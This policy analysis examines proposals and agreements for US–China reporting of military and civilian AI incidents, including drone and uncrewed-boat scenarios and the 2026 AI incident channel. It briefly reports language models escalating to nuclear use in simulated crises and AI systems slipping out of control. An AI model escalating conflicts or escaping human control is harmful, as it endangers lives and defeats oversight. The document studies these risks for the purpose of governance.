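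This result fits what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. President Donald Trump approved a strike and then called it off, saying that the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He also suggested that an Iranian officer had fired by mistake, although Iran insisted that it had shot the drone down deliberately. Evidently, a leader who doesn't want to retaliate finds an accident a convenient explanation, even when nobody has claimed one. An alert from A might therefore be useful even if B doesn't fully believe it, because it gives B's leaders something to tell people who want revenge.

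In Lin-Greenberg's games the drones were attacked, whereas at the reef a drone shoots B's sailors. The finding therefore doesn't carry over, and B may be angrier if a machine shot them than if a person did. The games also didn't compare the effects of a prompt apology with those of two days of silence, which is what a government would most like to know.

Research on AI has looked more at how machines escalate conflicts than at how people forgive machines' errors. In a wargame that RAND reported in 2020, players set their autonomous systems to act on their own partly to show resolve, and the systems' speed led to escalation nobody had intended. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London made three language models play national leaders against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In 86 per cent of the games at least one action went further than the model had chosen, and in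 95 per cent at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. Language models may not act as ministers would, and a simulation's designer can set how often accidents happen. Still, these games suggest that an adversary relying on AI advice might not readily accept a rival's explanation that something had gone wrong.

### What never reaches headquarters

A government can disclose an accident only if it knows about it. At Chernobyl, the plant's managers told Moscow for hours that the reactor was intact, and the radiation level they reported was only the highest their instruments could show. After the Revolutionary Guards shot down Flight PS752, Iran's president reportedly didn't learn the truth for more than two days, so some of the officials who denied the shootdown may have believed their own denials. Neither government could have sent an accurate alert in the first hours, even if it had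 wanted to.

Sometimes nobody notices an accident when it happens. In August 2007 a US Air Force crew loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber in North Dakota, thinking the missiles carried dummy warheads, and flew them to Louisiana. It took about 36 hours for anyone to realise the warheads were missing. Armed forces track nuclear weapons more carefully than almost anything else they own, and they will track the errors of an AI ship classifier less carefully.

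Official accident counts probably leave out events that base commanders settled quietly, because the government never learned of them. In 1981 the Pentagon published what it called a comprehensive list of 32 nuclear weapon accidents, but according to Kahn, details of hundreds more have come out since the Cold War. Some of the gap comes from secrecy and some from definitions of an accident.

Some near misses drop out at each stage before reaching headquarters, and the losses multiply. Suppose A's boats have 100 near misses in a year. If operators notice half of them and report 40 per cent of those, and squadron commanders pass on half of the reports, A's headquarters hears about ten. Even if A shares all of them, B hears about ten at most.

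Punishment makes officers even less willing to report near misses, which creates a conflict for A. Dismissing the officers responsible is one of the few ways to show a rival that an accident was not policy, but every other officer in the force sees the dismissals too. A launch crew that saw three colleagues lose their careers over the BrahMos accident has good reason to reconnect the right cable, correct the paperwork and say nothing about its own near miss. Immunity for those who report, as in American aviation, would weaken that reason, though B, with two wounded sailors, may want somebody punished.

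AI adds errors that may go unreported because nobody recognises them as near misses. If a classifier marks a fishing boat as hostile and the operator overrules it, the operator may consider this routine rather than a near miss. If the boat turns away before the gun is ready, nobody may ever learn that the classifier was wrong, because the log will show only that it identified an attack craft, which then left.

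## What designs have been proposed?

No existing agreement between rivals fits military AI well. The 1972 agreement covers only craft with crews, and India and Pakistan had promised to report nuclear accidents but not a stray cruise missile. Since 2021, American and Chinese researchers have proposed several arrangements. Most aim to stop a rival from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. Only a few would also have states explain the malfunction, and even fewer would cover near misses that the rival never noticed.

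### Rules for uncrewed craft

In their 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre outlined an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree on rules of the road for autonomous ships and aircraft, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and let their militaries settle questions directly. They might also set up a hotline for incidents under way. Horowitz and Scharre offered this as an idea to examine but did not recommend it.

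They also drew on prize law, which began in the twelfth century and told captains which ships they could attack in wartime and how to provide for the crews' safety. Captains needed these rules because they often could not contact their governments, and an autonomous boat without a radio link is in a similar position.

Rules work best when breaking them hurts the side that does it. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. Horowitz and Scharre suggest a similar rule for machines, a "shoot-second posture" in which autonomous craft fire only after someone has fired at them. At the reef, where State A's uncrewed boat shot first at State B's sailors, this rule would have helped more than any report. But it also gives a real attacker the first shot. In the First World War, submarines could obey prize law only by surfacing, which exposed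 them to attack, and the rules collapsed. States may be similarly tempted to let a small boat fire first if one missile can destroy it.

The idea has drawn some Chinese interest. Horowitz and Scharre cite a February 2020 article in which Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, argued for confidence-building measures on military AI and used the 1972 agreement as an example. In May 2026, the state-run magazine Beijing Review (2026) called for "dedicated risk-management channels for unmanned platforms". A later American article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes the proposed agreement mainly as a forum for sharing information about where militaries deploy systems that use machine learning. It suggests building on the existing US–China talks about incidents at sea.

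Shugart offers Washington three options. It could declare, alone or with allies, that it will apply the existing US–China rules to uncrewed craft. It could negotiate small amendments with Beijing to the same effect. Or it could seek a fuller deal, with areas where uncrewed craft would go unarmed during a crisis and a way to alert the other side that a craft has "gone rogue", meaning that its operator has lost control of it. Shugart's 2024 CNAS report adds agreed radio frequencies and a promise not to blind the other side's navigation sensors. Either side could exempt its uncrewed craft at any time from everything except a ban on arming them with nuclear weapons.

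Shugart prefers measures that the other side can check. State B can see where state A's boat is, how it moves, which lights it shows and what it broadcasts, but can't readily tell whether a person or a program is steering, or what the boat will do if somebody comes too close. By this standard a "gone rogue" message is weak, since B sees only a boat behaving oddly and has to take A's word for the reason. The message is more credible if A also says that B may sink the boat.

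### Channels for AI incidents in general

The 2023 OpenAI–Berkeley workshop approached the problem from AI developers' side. Shoker and colleagues report that participants suggested a database of international security incidents caused by foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The database might focus on unusual vulnerabilities and on behaviour that emerged without being designed. To protect contributors, participants suggested methods used in other industries, such as anonymisation, encryption, non-disclosure agreements and trusted third parties. The simplest form of sharing could be an informal meeting between companies. None of the proceedings' named authors worked for a Chinese institution, so the workshop provides little evidence of what Beijing would accept.

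Wang's undated brief, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, gives the most exact criteria for when to report. A government would report when an AI system kills or seriously harms more than one person, causes losses above $200,000, or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. It would send a short summary within 48 hours through existing secure contact points. The summary would include a model card (a standard description of a model's uses and limits) and describe the failure, the damage, whether the failure is contained, and the next steps. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, and a working group of developers from both countries would review the reports.

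Wang meant the thresholds for advanced civilian AI, and they give odd results for weapons. A should report an incident if its boat seriously wounds two sailors, but need not if it wounds only one. A should also report a large drone crashing into its own coastal waters because of a software fault, even if no foreigner was nearby, because the drone costs far more than $200,000.

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published provisional recommendations in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* after the May 2026 summit in Beijing. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The two governments would use the channel to share technical facts about common dangers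 such as loss of control or stolen models. They would not use it for intelligence or accusations, and they would deal elsewhere with acts that were clearly hostile and attributed to a state.

They argue that existing lines are too slow and lack technical staff. A call on the Defense Telephone Link between the two defence ministries, for example, needs 48 hours' notice. They also propose using the new channel for routine exchanges between emergencies, so that officials on both sides know how it works. That seems sensible, because an officer who has never used a line will hesitate to admit a shooting over it.

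*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren (IAPS, September 2026), proposes a standing body modelled on the two countries' yearly maritime safety talks. The body would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry. The proposal is one of the few that cover both alerts and safety reports.

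### What the US–China expert dialogue proposed

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security. Participants have proposed several measures that deal directly with military incidents.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases (initiation, action, effect and response), and three other participants reply. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, suggests that the two countries draw up a common list of failure types and standardise what they tell each other when an AI-enabled platform has unintended effects. He would also have them announce peacetime exercises that use AI, such as those with drone swarms, and share the safety lessons afterwards.

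Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposes a detailed log of errors, including cases where an autonomous drone misidentifies a target. Sun presents the log as a way to tell kinds of failure apart and doesn't say that rivals should exchange logs. Still, such a log would record classifier errors that operators otherwise correct and forget. Sun also lists "post-operation reporting" among the ways to reduce suspicion.

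Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by one American and one Chinese author, followed in September 2026. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang worries most about cyber conflict, where one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Sisson, the American author, argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. By mid-September neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

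The most practical Chinese design comes from Qi Haotian, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a Tsinghua collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. Qi proposes a channel to "verify whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", without trying to solve the crisis, and suggests a minimal template for the first message. In the same collection, Xiao Qian gives the reason for such a channel, warning that "system failures may increasingly be seen as hostile intent".

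| Proposal | Trigger | Content | Timing | Sender and recipient | Protection | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Autonomous craft deployed in a disputed area, or an incident involving one | Deployments, and how craft will behave | Before deployment; perhaps live, by hotline | Military to military | Private talks | Military consultations |
| Shoker and colleagues, 2023 | Left open | Vulnerabilities and unexpected model behaviour | No deadline | Companies or governments, perhaps through a shared body | Anonymity, encryption, third parties | Perhaps an international response team |
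| Shugart, 2024 | Loss of control of an uncrewed craft | That nobody effectively controls it | While it is out of control | Military to military | Right to suspend most measures | Existing maritime talks |
| Wang's brief, undated | More than one person killed or seriously harmed, losses over $200,000, or an hour's serious disruption | Model card, failure, containment, damage, next steps | Within 48 hours | National contact points | Voluntary, confidential, non-punitive | Joint group of developers |
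| Elmgren and Koh, 2026 | AI event that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Technical facts | Fast, in three tiers | Foreign ministries and civilian AI agencies | Voluntary; no intelligence or blame | Routine exchanges |
| Godek and Elmgren, 2026 | Whatever the two sides define as an incident | Risks, incidents, domestic rules | By agreed procedures | Civilian and military subgroups | Narrow scope | Review after incidents |
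| Jiang, in AsiaOne, 2026 | Unusual operation by an AI system | Whether it was accidental, unauthorised or under investigation | Before the rival treats it as deliberate | Military to military | None reported | None reported |
| Qi, in Xiao and colleagues, 2026 | AI-related accident or anomaly | Time window, sector, confidence in attribution, signs of spoofing, containment | Promptly | Government to government | No settling of blame in real time | Regular talks on military AI |

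The designs are weakest in the protection column. None specifies what happens if a report leaks or who would enforce a promise not to punish, and they include little about the officers who would have to supply the facts.

### Should soldiers or civilians run it?

Elmgren and Koh want civilian hosts because political quarrels disrupt military contacts first. When China cancelled military talks over Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, for example, the Defense Telephone Link became practically unusable. But some of their own examples show that a civilian line can fail too. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline, which connects the two capitals' political leaders, went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the 2001 collision off Hainan.

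Godek and Elmgren propose that the two countries adapt existing military channels to cover military AI in the physical world, including the boat at the reef. The two proposals, both co-written by Elmgren, are compatible if civilian agencies handle stolen models and runaway software while defence ministries handle boats and drones. The hard cases would be those that are both civilian and military, such as a commercial chatbot in a military headquarters.

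Chinese scholars disagree on how to proceed. Jiang wants a military hotline, and Qi wants regular talks on military AI. Sun thinks the two countries should deepen the principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation", and sees more room for cooperation outside the military. Sun's approach may be closer to what Beijing would accept soon, but a channel that followed it wouldn't help during an incident at the reef.

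The case for a military line seems stronger for alerts. If A's boat is still shooting, the message has to reach someone who can order B's ships to hold fire. An official at China's internet regulator, one of the civilian hosts that Elmgren and Koh suggest, would first have to find the right admiral. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least eight Chinese bodies with a part in AI policy, including the military, and nine American ones, none of which is clearly in charge. A week's delay in finding the right office would be acceptable only for a safety report. A line could also combine civilian and military staff, as the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center does with a State Department director and a senior military officer as deputy.

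Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that any hotline will work quickly. According to AsiaOne, she wrote in January that Chinese officials avoid talking to the Americans until their leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. This applies to civilian officials as well. Qi's short template might help a little, because leaders could approve the form in advance and let a duty officer fill in the time, the sector and the steps taken to contain the problem. A junior officer would still be afraid to fill in the attribution field, which might have to stay blank in the first message.

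### Two countries or many?

Elmgren and Koh prefer a two-party arrangement, because the United States and China lead in advanced AI and each extra member brings its own agenda. Shugart agrees that two countries can reach a deal more easily, but also likes how the Pacific navies' code for unplanned encounters came about. Many navies worked it out together, and the United States and China then cited it in their own agreement. According to Shugart's CNAS report, China prefers multilateral verification to bilateral verification and tends to want trust before it accepts any checking, while Western governments usually hope that checking will create trust.

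A two-party channel would also leave out many of the people at risk. The Philippines and Vietnam claim reefs in the South China Sea, and a line between Beijing and Washington would not help a Philippine crew that came under fire from a Chinese drone boat. But the workshop participants warned that if a third major power joined, one of the three might exploit crisis communication between the other two, for instance by faking a message. Kahl's list includes a partial remedy, in which Washington and Beijing would agree never to use AI to imitate each other's communications and would set up ways to verify voices and texts.

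The best compromise may be to send alerts between the two forces involved and to discuss safety lessons in a larger group.

### How much would the rival learn?

Jiang's hotline and Shugart's loss-of-control signal are only for alerts. They require little from the sender but would not help prevent a second failure. Wang's 48-hour summary would arrive too late to stop retaliation and probably too early to give the cause. India's first statement about its stray missile would have roughly met Wang's deadline, but it came after Pakistan had decided not to fire back. A better design would split the summary into a few facts within the hour and an explanation some months later.

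The proposals differ just as much on failures inside a state's own force. Shugart prefers verifiable measures, which favours reports on encounters, where the other state has its own radar tracks and photographs. That also gives the reporting state a reason to be careful about explaining them. The CNAS report notes that a rival might provoke an uncrewed craft to study its programming, and calls the result "stimulative intelligence". A rival that did this would find an official account of what the craft had classified as a threat useful.

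Sun's log would capture internal failures, but B couldn't check it and A would be unlikely to hand it over. Kahl's readouts after exercises look more realistic. A would already have announced the exercise, so a report on it wouldn't reveal that the system existed. Because A would choose the scenario, the report also wouldn't have to disclose real patrols or rules of engagement. If a boat in the exercise mistook a tug for an attack craft, A could describe the mistake at the next meeting and B could test for it. But A would also choose which mistakes to mention, and exercises tend to be more orderly than real operations at the reef on a rainy night.

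Which events a design would cover depends on its definitions. Elmgren and Koh's definition covers an event that "requires an urgent large-scale response", such as a runaway cyberattack. It would probably exclude the shooting of two sailors, and would certainly exclude a cancelled shot. Kahl's common list of failures could include near misses, but only if both governments agreed to add them.

### Who would keep the reports?

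The workshop participants thought incident sharing might need a multilateral body, which they compared to the computer emergency response teams that many countries run to handle cyberattacks. Those teams are a useful model partly because each one collects reports in its own country and decides what to share with its counterparts, which does not require a central store of reports that spies could break into.

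Wang would start with national AI institutes and eventually hand coordination to an international one. In the meantime, developers from both countries would review the reports. That review might work for a chatbot company, but a military contractor's engineers could lose their clearances, or go to prison, for discussing a classified targeting system with Chinese colleagues. Officials with authority to declassify would have to attend, which would make the group much like existing military talks.

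Neither IAPS proposal relies on a neutral body to hold the reports. Two rivals would exchange so few reports, and could recognise each other's so easily, that such a body would add little secrecy. It might be more useful for checking claims of malfunction, if both sides trusted it to examine a log and disclose only whether the log supported the claim. None of the proposals covered here gives a neutral body that role.

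### What happened when people tried the measures out?

Shugart tested the report's options in a tabletop exercise, in which players talk through an invented crisis, and concludes that such measures may do little once a full-blown crisis has begun. One reason is that governments might then want to use uncrewed craft against each other on purpose, and a rule about safe distances won't stop a government that wants to do so. Shooting down a drone shows resolve without killing anyone, which gives leaders a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder between doing nothing and attacking people.

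This fits the earlier wargames, in which players retaliated less for a lost drone than for a lost crew. It also weakens the case for alerts, though Shugart doesn't draw this conclusion. If both sides use drones to send deliberate messages, B has more reason to read A's malfunction as one of them. But the exercise mainly tested limits on conduct. An alert doesn't take away any of A's military options, so A might continue sending alerts even after it had stopped keeping its distance. A single exercise can't settle this, and the result of any such game depends heavily on how the players imagine Beijing would behave.

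The record on the border between India and China is similarly mixed. Several agreements to keep the border calm did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020. But because the agreements had discouraged firearms, the soldiers fought mostly with fists and clubs, which probably reduced the number of deaths.

A reporting agreement could do harm in a crisis. CNAS warns that a state may treat the other side's violation as a justification for escalating. Suppose A and B have agreed to report any shooting within an hour. If A's boat fires and B hears nothing within the hour, B may conclude that the shooting was deliberate, when A's duty officer is still trying to reach a minister. Without the agreement, B would have had no reason to read anything into an hour of silence. A vaguer promise to report "as soon as possible" would be less useful in ordinary times, but it would reduce this risk in a crisis.

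Shugart proposes putting the measures in place while relations are normal, when they may prevent the crisis from starting. Regular meetings could help with that, but Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or collapsed over unrelated disputes.

### The Chinese ship under two designs

In the spring of 2026, a chatbot's error about cargo nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. The incident is a hard test for any of the proposals because people made every decision and nobody was hurt.

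Under Wang's scheme, the United States would not have had to report the incident to China, because nobody was killed or injured, no infrastructure failed, and the ship sailed on with its cargo. China would not have learned of it until CNN published the story months later.

If the boarding had gone ahead and two Chinese sailors had died, the American military would have had to report the incident within 48 hours. It would have disclosed that a language model had misidentified the cargo, that the military had withdrawn the intelligence report, how many people had been hurt, and what it was doing to prevent a repeat. Chinese leaders could have compared this with the crew's account and used it to argue against retaliation. But they would still have faced an armed boarding that American commanders had ordered. Chinese intelligence would also have learned from the model card which model American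 analysts were using. Since the chatbot had drawn partly on open sources, China could then have planted false material online for it to find.

Godek and Elmgren's standing dialogue could have produced a report on the near miss itself, but only if the two governments had agreed on a definition that covered near misses and intelligence errors. Suppose they had. The United States would then have owed China an account, perhaps at the next regular meeting. An invented version might read as follows:

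"An analyst used a language model to combine several sources about a merchant ship. The model misstated the cargo. The analyst then used AI to put the answer into a standard report, which did not show how it had been produced. Forces prepared to act on the report. A check against the original sources found the error, and the operation was cancelled."

Beijing could have used this account to check whether its own headquarters had the same weakness, and to require labels on AI-generated claims. It would also have guessed that the ship was Chinese, since Washington would have had little reason to mention another country's ship. It could have identified the ship from its own shipping records, told Chinese companies to guard their manifests more carefully, and publicly demanded an apology. At the review meeting, Chinese officials would have asked which intelligence the analyst had used, and the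 Americans would have refused to say.

The United States could have avoided most of this by leaving the ship and the operation out of its report, and China would still have received nearly all of the safety lesson. But China would not have found out that American forces had almost boarded one of its ships, which is probably what it would most want to know.

An alert would have been useful only for a short time, after officials found the error and while aircraft were still in the air. If the ship's crew had seen the aircraft and called home, a prompt message that no boarding would take place might have calmed Beijing. Jiang's hotline could have carried the message, but the proposed labels fit badly because the operation was neither accidental nor unauthorised. Commanders had prepared it deliberately, based on a false report. Unless the Americans were willing to admit that they had believed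 a chatbot, they could truthfully have said only that the matter was under investigation.

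## What have the United States and China agreed, and does it cover military incidents?

The United States and China have adopted none of these designs, but in September 2026 they agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and on an **AI incident channel** for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. Each government published a single sentence about the channel, and neither mentions weapons or excludes them. Later remarks suggest that officials are thinking mostly of advanced commercial models. As far as public reports show, the channel was not yet working in late November.

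### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, mainly about its military uses. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw such talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

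In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement limited what each side should do with AI but gave neither a way to report a failure. It also left out military AI unrelated to nuclear launches, which is nearly all of it.

Official talks then lapsed until President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start a new dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one. By early September, the two countries were preparing to hold the dialogue in the middle of that month. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported for Reuters that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American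 side.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue, held as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This explains why the texts published after the summit refer to a "next" exchange.

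Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written that afternoon, said the leaders had reached no formal AI agreement. The White House did not announce the dialogue and the channel until late that night.

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations, an American non-profit, that the two governments were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a Russian state media report in Chinese, also reports him saying that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

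It is unclear whether the two countries have held a dialogue session since September. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next session as due in November when it appeared on 24 November. There is no clear public report that a session took place in the last six days of the month, or that the line has carried its first message. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

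### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House announced the agreement first, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the Chinese government followed with its own English text on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), posted by the website ChinaTechNews, quotes the AI passages from both. The passages are almost identical except in these places.

| | White House | Chinese government |
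|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese texts don't support this. The English version uses "AI" throughout, and China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) uses 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

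The Trump administration simply prefers the term "superintelligence" to "AI", so the difference in wording probably has no practical effect unless one side wants an excuse not to report something. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Under that definition, the American text would exclude a patrol boat's ship classifier and nearly all other AI that armed forces use.

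The Chinese word for "incident", 事件, is also fairly broad. It can simply mean "event", and unlike 事故 ("accident"), it doesn't imply that something broke or that anyone was hurt, so it would cover both near misses and intelligence errors. The different dates for the next exchange matter less, although a session held in October would have satisfied only the American version.

The two governments' accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes a more general position to Xi alone, saying he wanted the two countries to guard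 against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It doesn't mention military decisions.

Bessent also described the commitment in more than one way, speaking first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions" and a "major military operation". A small uncrewed boat firing a machine gun near a reef is a military decision but hardly a major operation, so the reef shooting would break only the broader version. It might not break even that one, because an operator ashore had ten seconds to forbid the shot and was therefore "involved". The near miss with the Chinese ship would break neither version, because people made every decision in it. Neither Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks nor the Xinhua account mentions the incident channel.

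### What the public texts leave open

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the fact sheet does not define an incident. At the New York talks, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, says the problem is who decides what counts as such a threat. According to the commentary, Beijing insists on equal treatment and doesn't want one side to set the threshold alone.

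The number of messages could depend heavily on the reporting threshold. Huxiu cites a Stanford report that counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, and the British organisation CLTR, which had recorded 1,664 cases of AI slipping out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July. If the channel had covered every case on CLTR's list, it would have carried about ten messages a day that July, and a duty officer would soon have stopped reading them carefully. A channel limited to events that could start a war might carry no messages for years, and nobody would know whether it worked.

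Officials haven't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent has led the talks for the United States, but a treasury secretary can't monitor a channel around the clock, and the Treasury has no obvious office for judging whether a drone has malfunctioned. Huxiu reported that no Chinese body had clearly taken responsibility for the channel by late September.

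The only public detail on timing is Bessent's word "promptly", or its equivalent in translation, which could mean ten minutes or two days. The public texts also don't specify whether the receiving state must acknowledge the message, may ask questions, or must keep the contents confidential. Confidentiality matters because a state would write an alert very differently if the recipient could pass it to the press.

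China's negotiators seem to have put off these questions for lack of time. A person involved in the Chinese side of the talks said the two countries planned to take up specifics in November, according to *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The two countries would first need to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which events to report, how soon, with what information, and what to do if one side doesn't report.

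The post also argues for safety reports, though it doesn't use the term. It argues that nobody can learn how the risks develop without a record of cases, and that such a record depends on notifications. American officials have mostly described a warning line, on which each side would need to report only that something has happened. If the Chinese negotiators share the post's view, they may also want to know the causes, and American officials would have to decide how much to explain.

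### Would a weapon or an intelligence tool count?

On their wording alone, both texts cover military incidents. They refer to "incidents" involving AI and, unlike the EU's AI Act, make no exception for armed forces. The American proposal in New York was about threats to national security, and few AI failures threaten it more directly than an uncrewed boat shooting at foreign sailors. A good argument also exists for starting with weapons. In May 2026, CNAS (2026) called military AI the most tractable subject for American and Chinese talks because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation.

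The surrounding evidence suggests that military incidents are not the focus. EconoTimes reports that Bessent wants either side to be able to warn about serious incidents involving "its models", which sounds like the products of AI companies. That wording is weak evidence, because Sputnik's version refers more broadly to serious incidents related to AI. But Yuyuan Tantian's examples are also models that escape or slip out of control, and the Caixin article calls for the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system.

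ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed at the summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. If they had meant the AI line to carry reports of misfiring drones, they would have had less reason to pursue separate military communications. Officials may therefore expect the Pentagon to report the boat at the reef through military lines, which Beijing tends to cut off when relations are bad.

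If the boat fired, the Treasury's lead role would slow communication with China's military. The American commander would have to tell the Pentagon, the Pentagon would have to tell the Treasury, and Bessent's staff would have to reach the staff of He Lifeng, a vice premier who runs economic policy. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. He Lifeng is not a member, so his staff would still have to get the message to someone who could order Chinese ships to hold their fire.

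The Treasury still has some advantages. Bessent and He already meet regularly, and both can reach their presidents. Their talks have also continued through several disputes about AI. Huxiu notes that the Chinese delegation still came to New York after three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies on 8 September of distillation (training models on the outputs of American ones). On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, but Trump and Xi still met three days later.

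The near miss with the Chinese ship would fit the channel better than the reef shooting does, because a chatbot caused it. Huxiu notes that CNN published its story on 18 September, the New York talks took place on 20 September, and the official texts appeared on 26 September. Neither government has connected these events, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson claimed to know nothing about the ship when asked. Reuters had reported plans for the talks two weeks before CNN's story, so the story can't have caused the dialogue. It may have led the governments to set up the channel sooner, and officials may have known about the ship before CNN reported on it.

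Washington probably would not have used the channel if it had existed that spring. The mistake affected China's security much more than America's, but American officials would have decided whether it was serious enough to report. They had stopped the operation in time and had good reason to think that nobody in Beijing knew. Their silence would at least have been a breach if the two countries had shared a definition that included near misses, but without that definition nobody could call it one.

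### The risk reduction centres of 1987

Supporters of the channel often point to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in September 1987. Senator Sam Nunn had campaigned for them with Senator John Warner, who had signed the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as navy secretary. The American centre is in the State Department and its counterpart is in the defence ministry in Moscow.

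Staff at each centre are on duty around the clock and exchange written messages over a secure link, in formats that the two governments have agreed. For example, a 1988 agreement requires each side to announce the launch of a strategic ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. An American officer fills in those fields and sends the form. The Russian officer knows what each field means, so nobody has to interpret diplomatic phrasing or consult a minister about what the Americans mean.

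The US and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023 under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons. Staff who regularly send routine messages learn how the system works and notice when it doesn't. The leaders' hotline is a separate system for crises, but its operators have long tested it every hour for the same reason.

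Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees a further advantage in short, formatted messages, because agreeing on a form makes governments work out technical and organisational details that they would otherwise leave vague. To include a "system involved" field, they have to decide which systems count, and to include a "status" field, they have to decide how an officer would know that a drone was back under control. Drafting the form might therefore be useful even if neither side sent one for years.

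The comparison is limited because a government announcing a missile test knows what it is going to do, whereas an AI incident is a surprise that it may not understand for weeks. The rival can also check a launch notice with its own satellites, but it could not check a claim that software had misread a hull. Sending a launch notice doesn't embarrass anybody, either. The thousands of messages therefore show that rivals can keep a line open and staffed for decades, but they are weak evidence of whether a government would use it to admit a mistake.

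The centres' work on cyber incidents is a closer precedent. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to extend the link to cover such incidents. The first reported use for this purpose came in October 2016, when the Obama administration warned Moscow about interference in the American election. As with most reports under the 1972 agreement, the sender was complaining about the other side's conduct. Governments could easily use an AI channel the same way, asking about each other's suspicious software and never mentioning their own.

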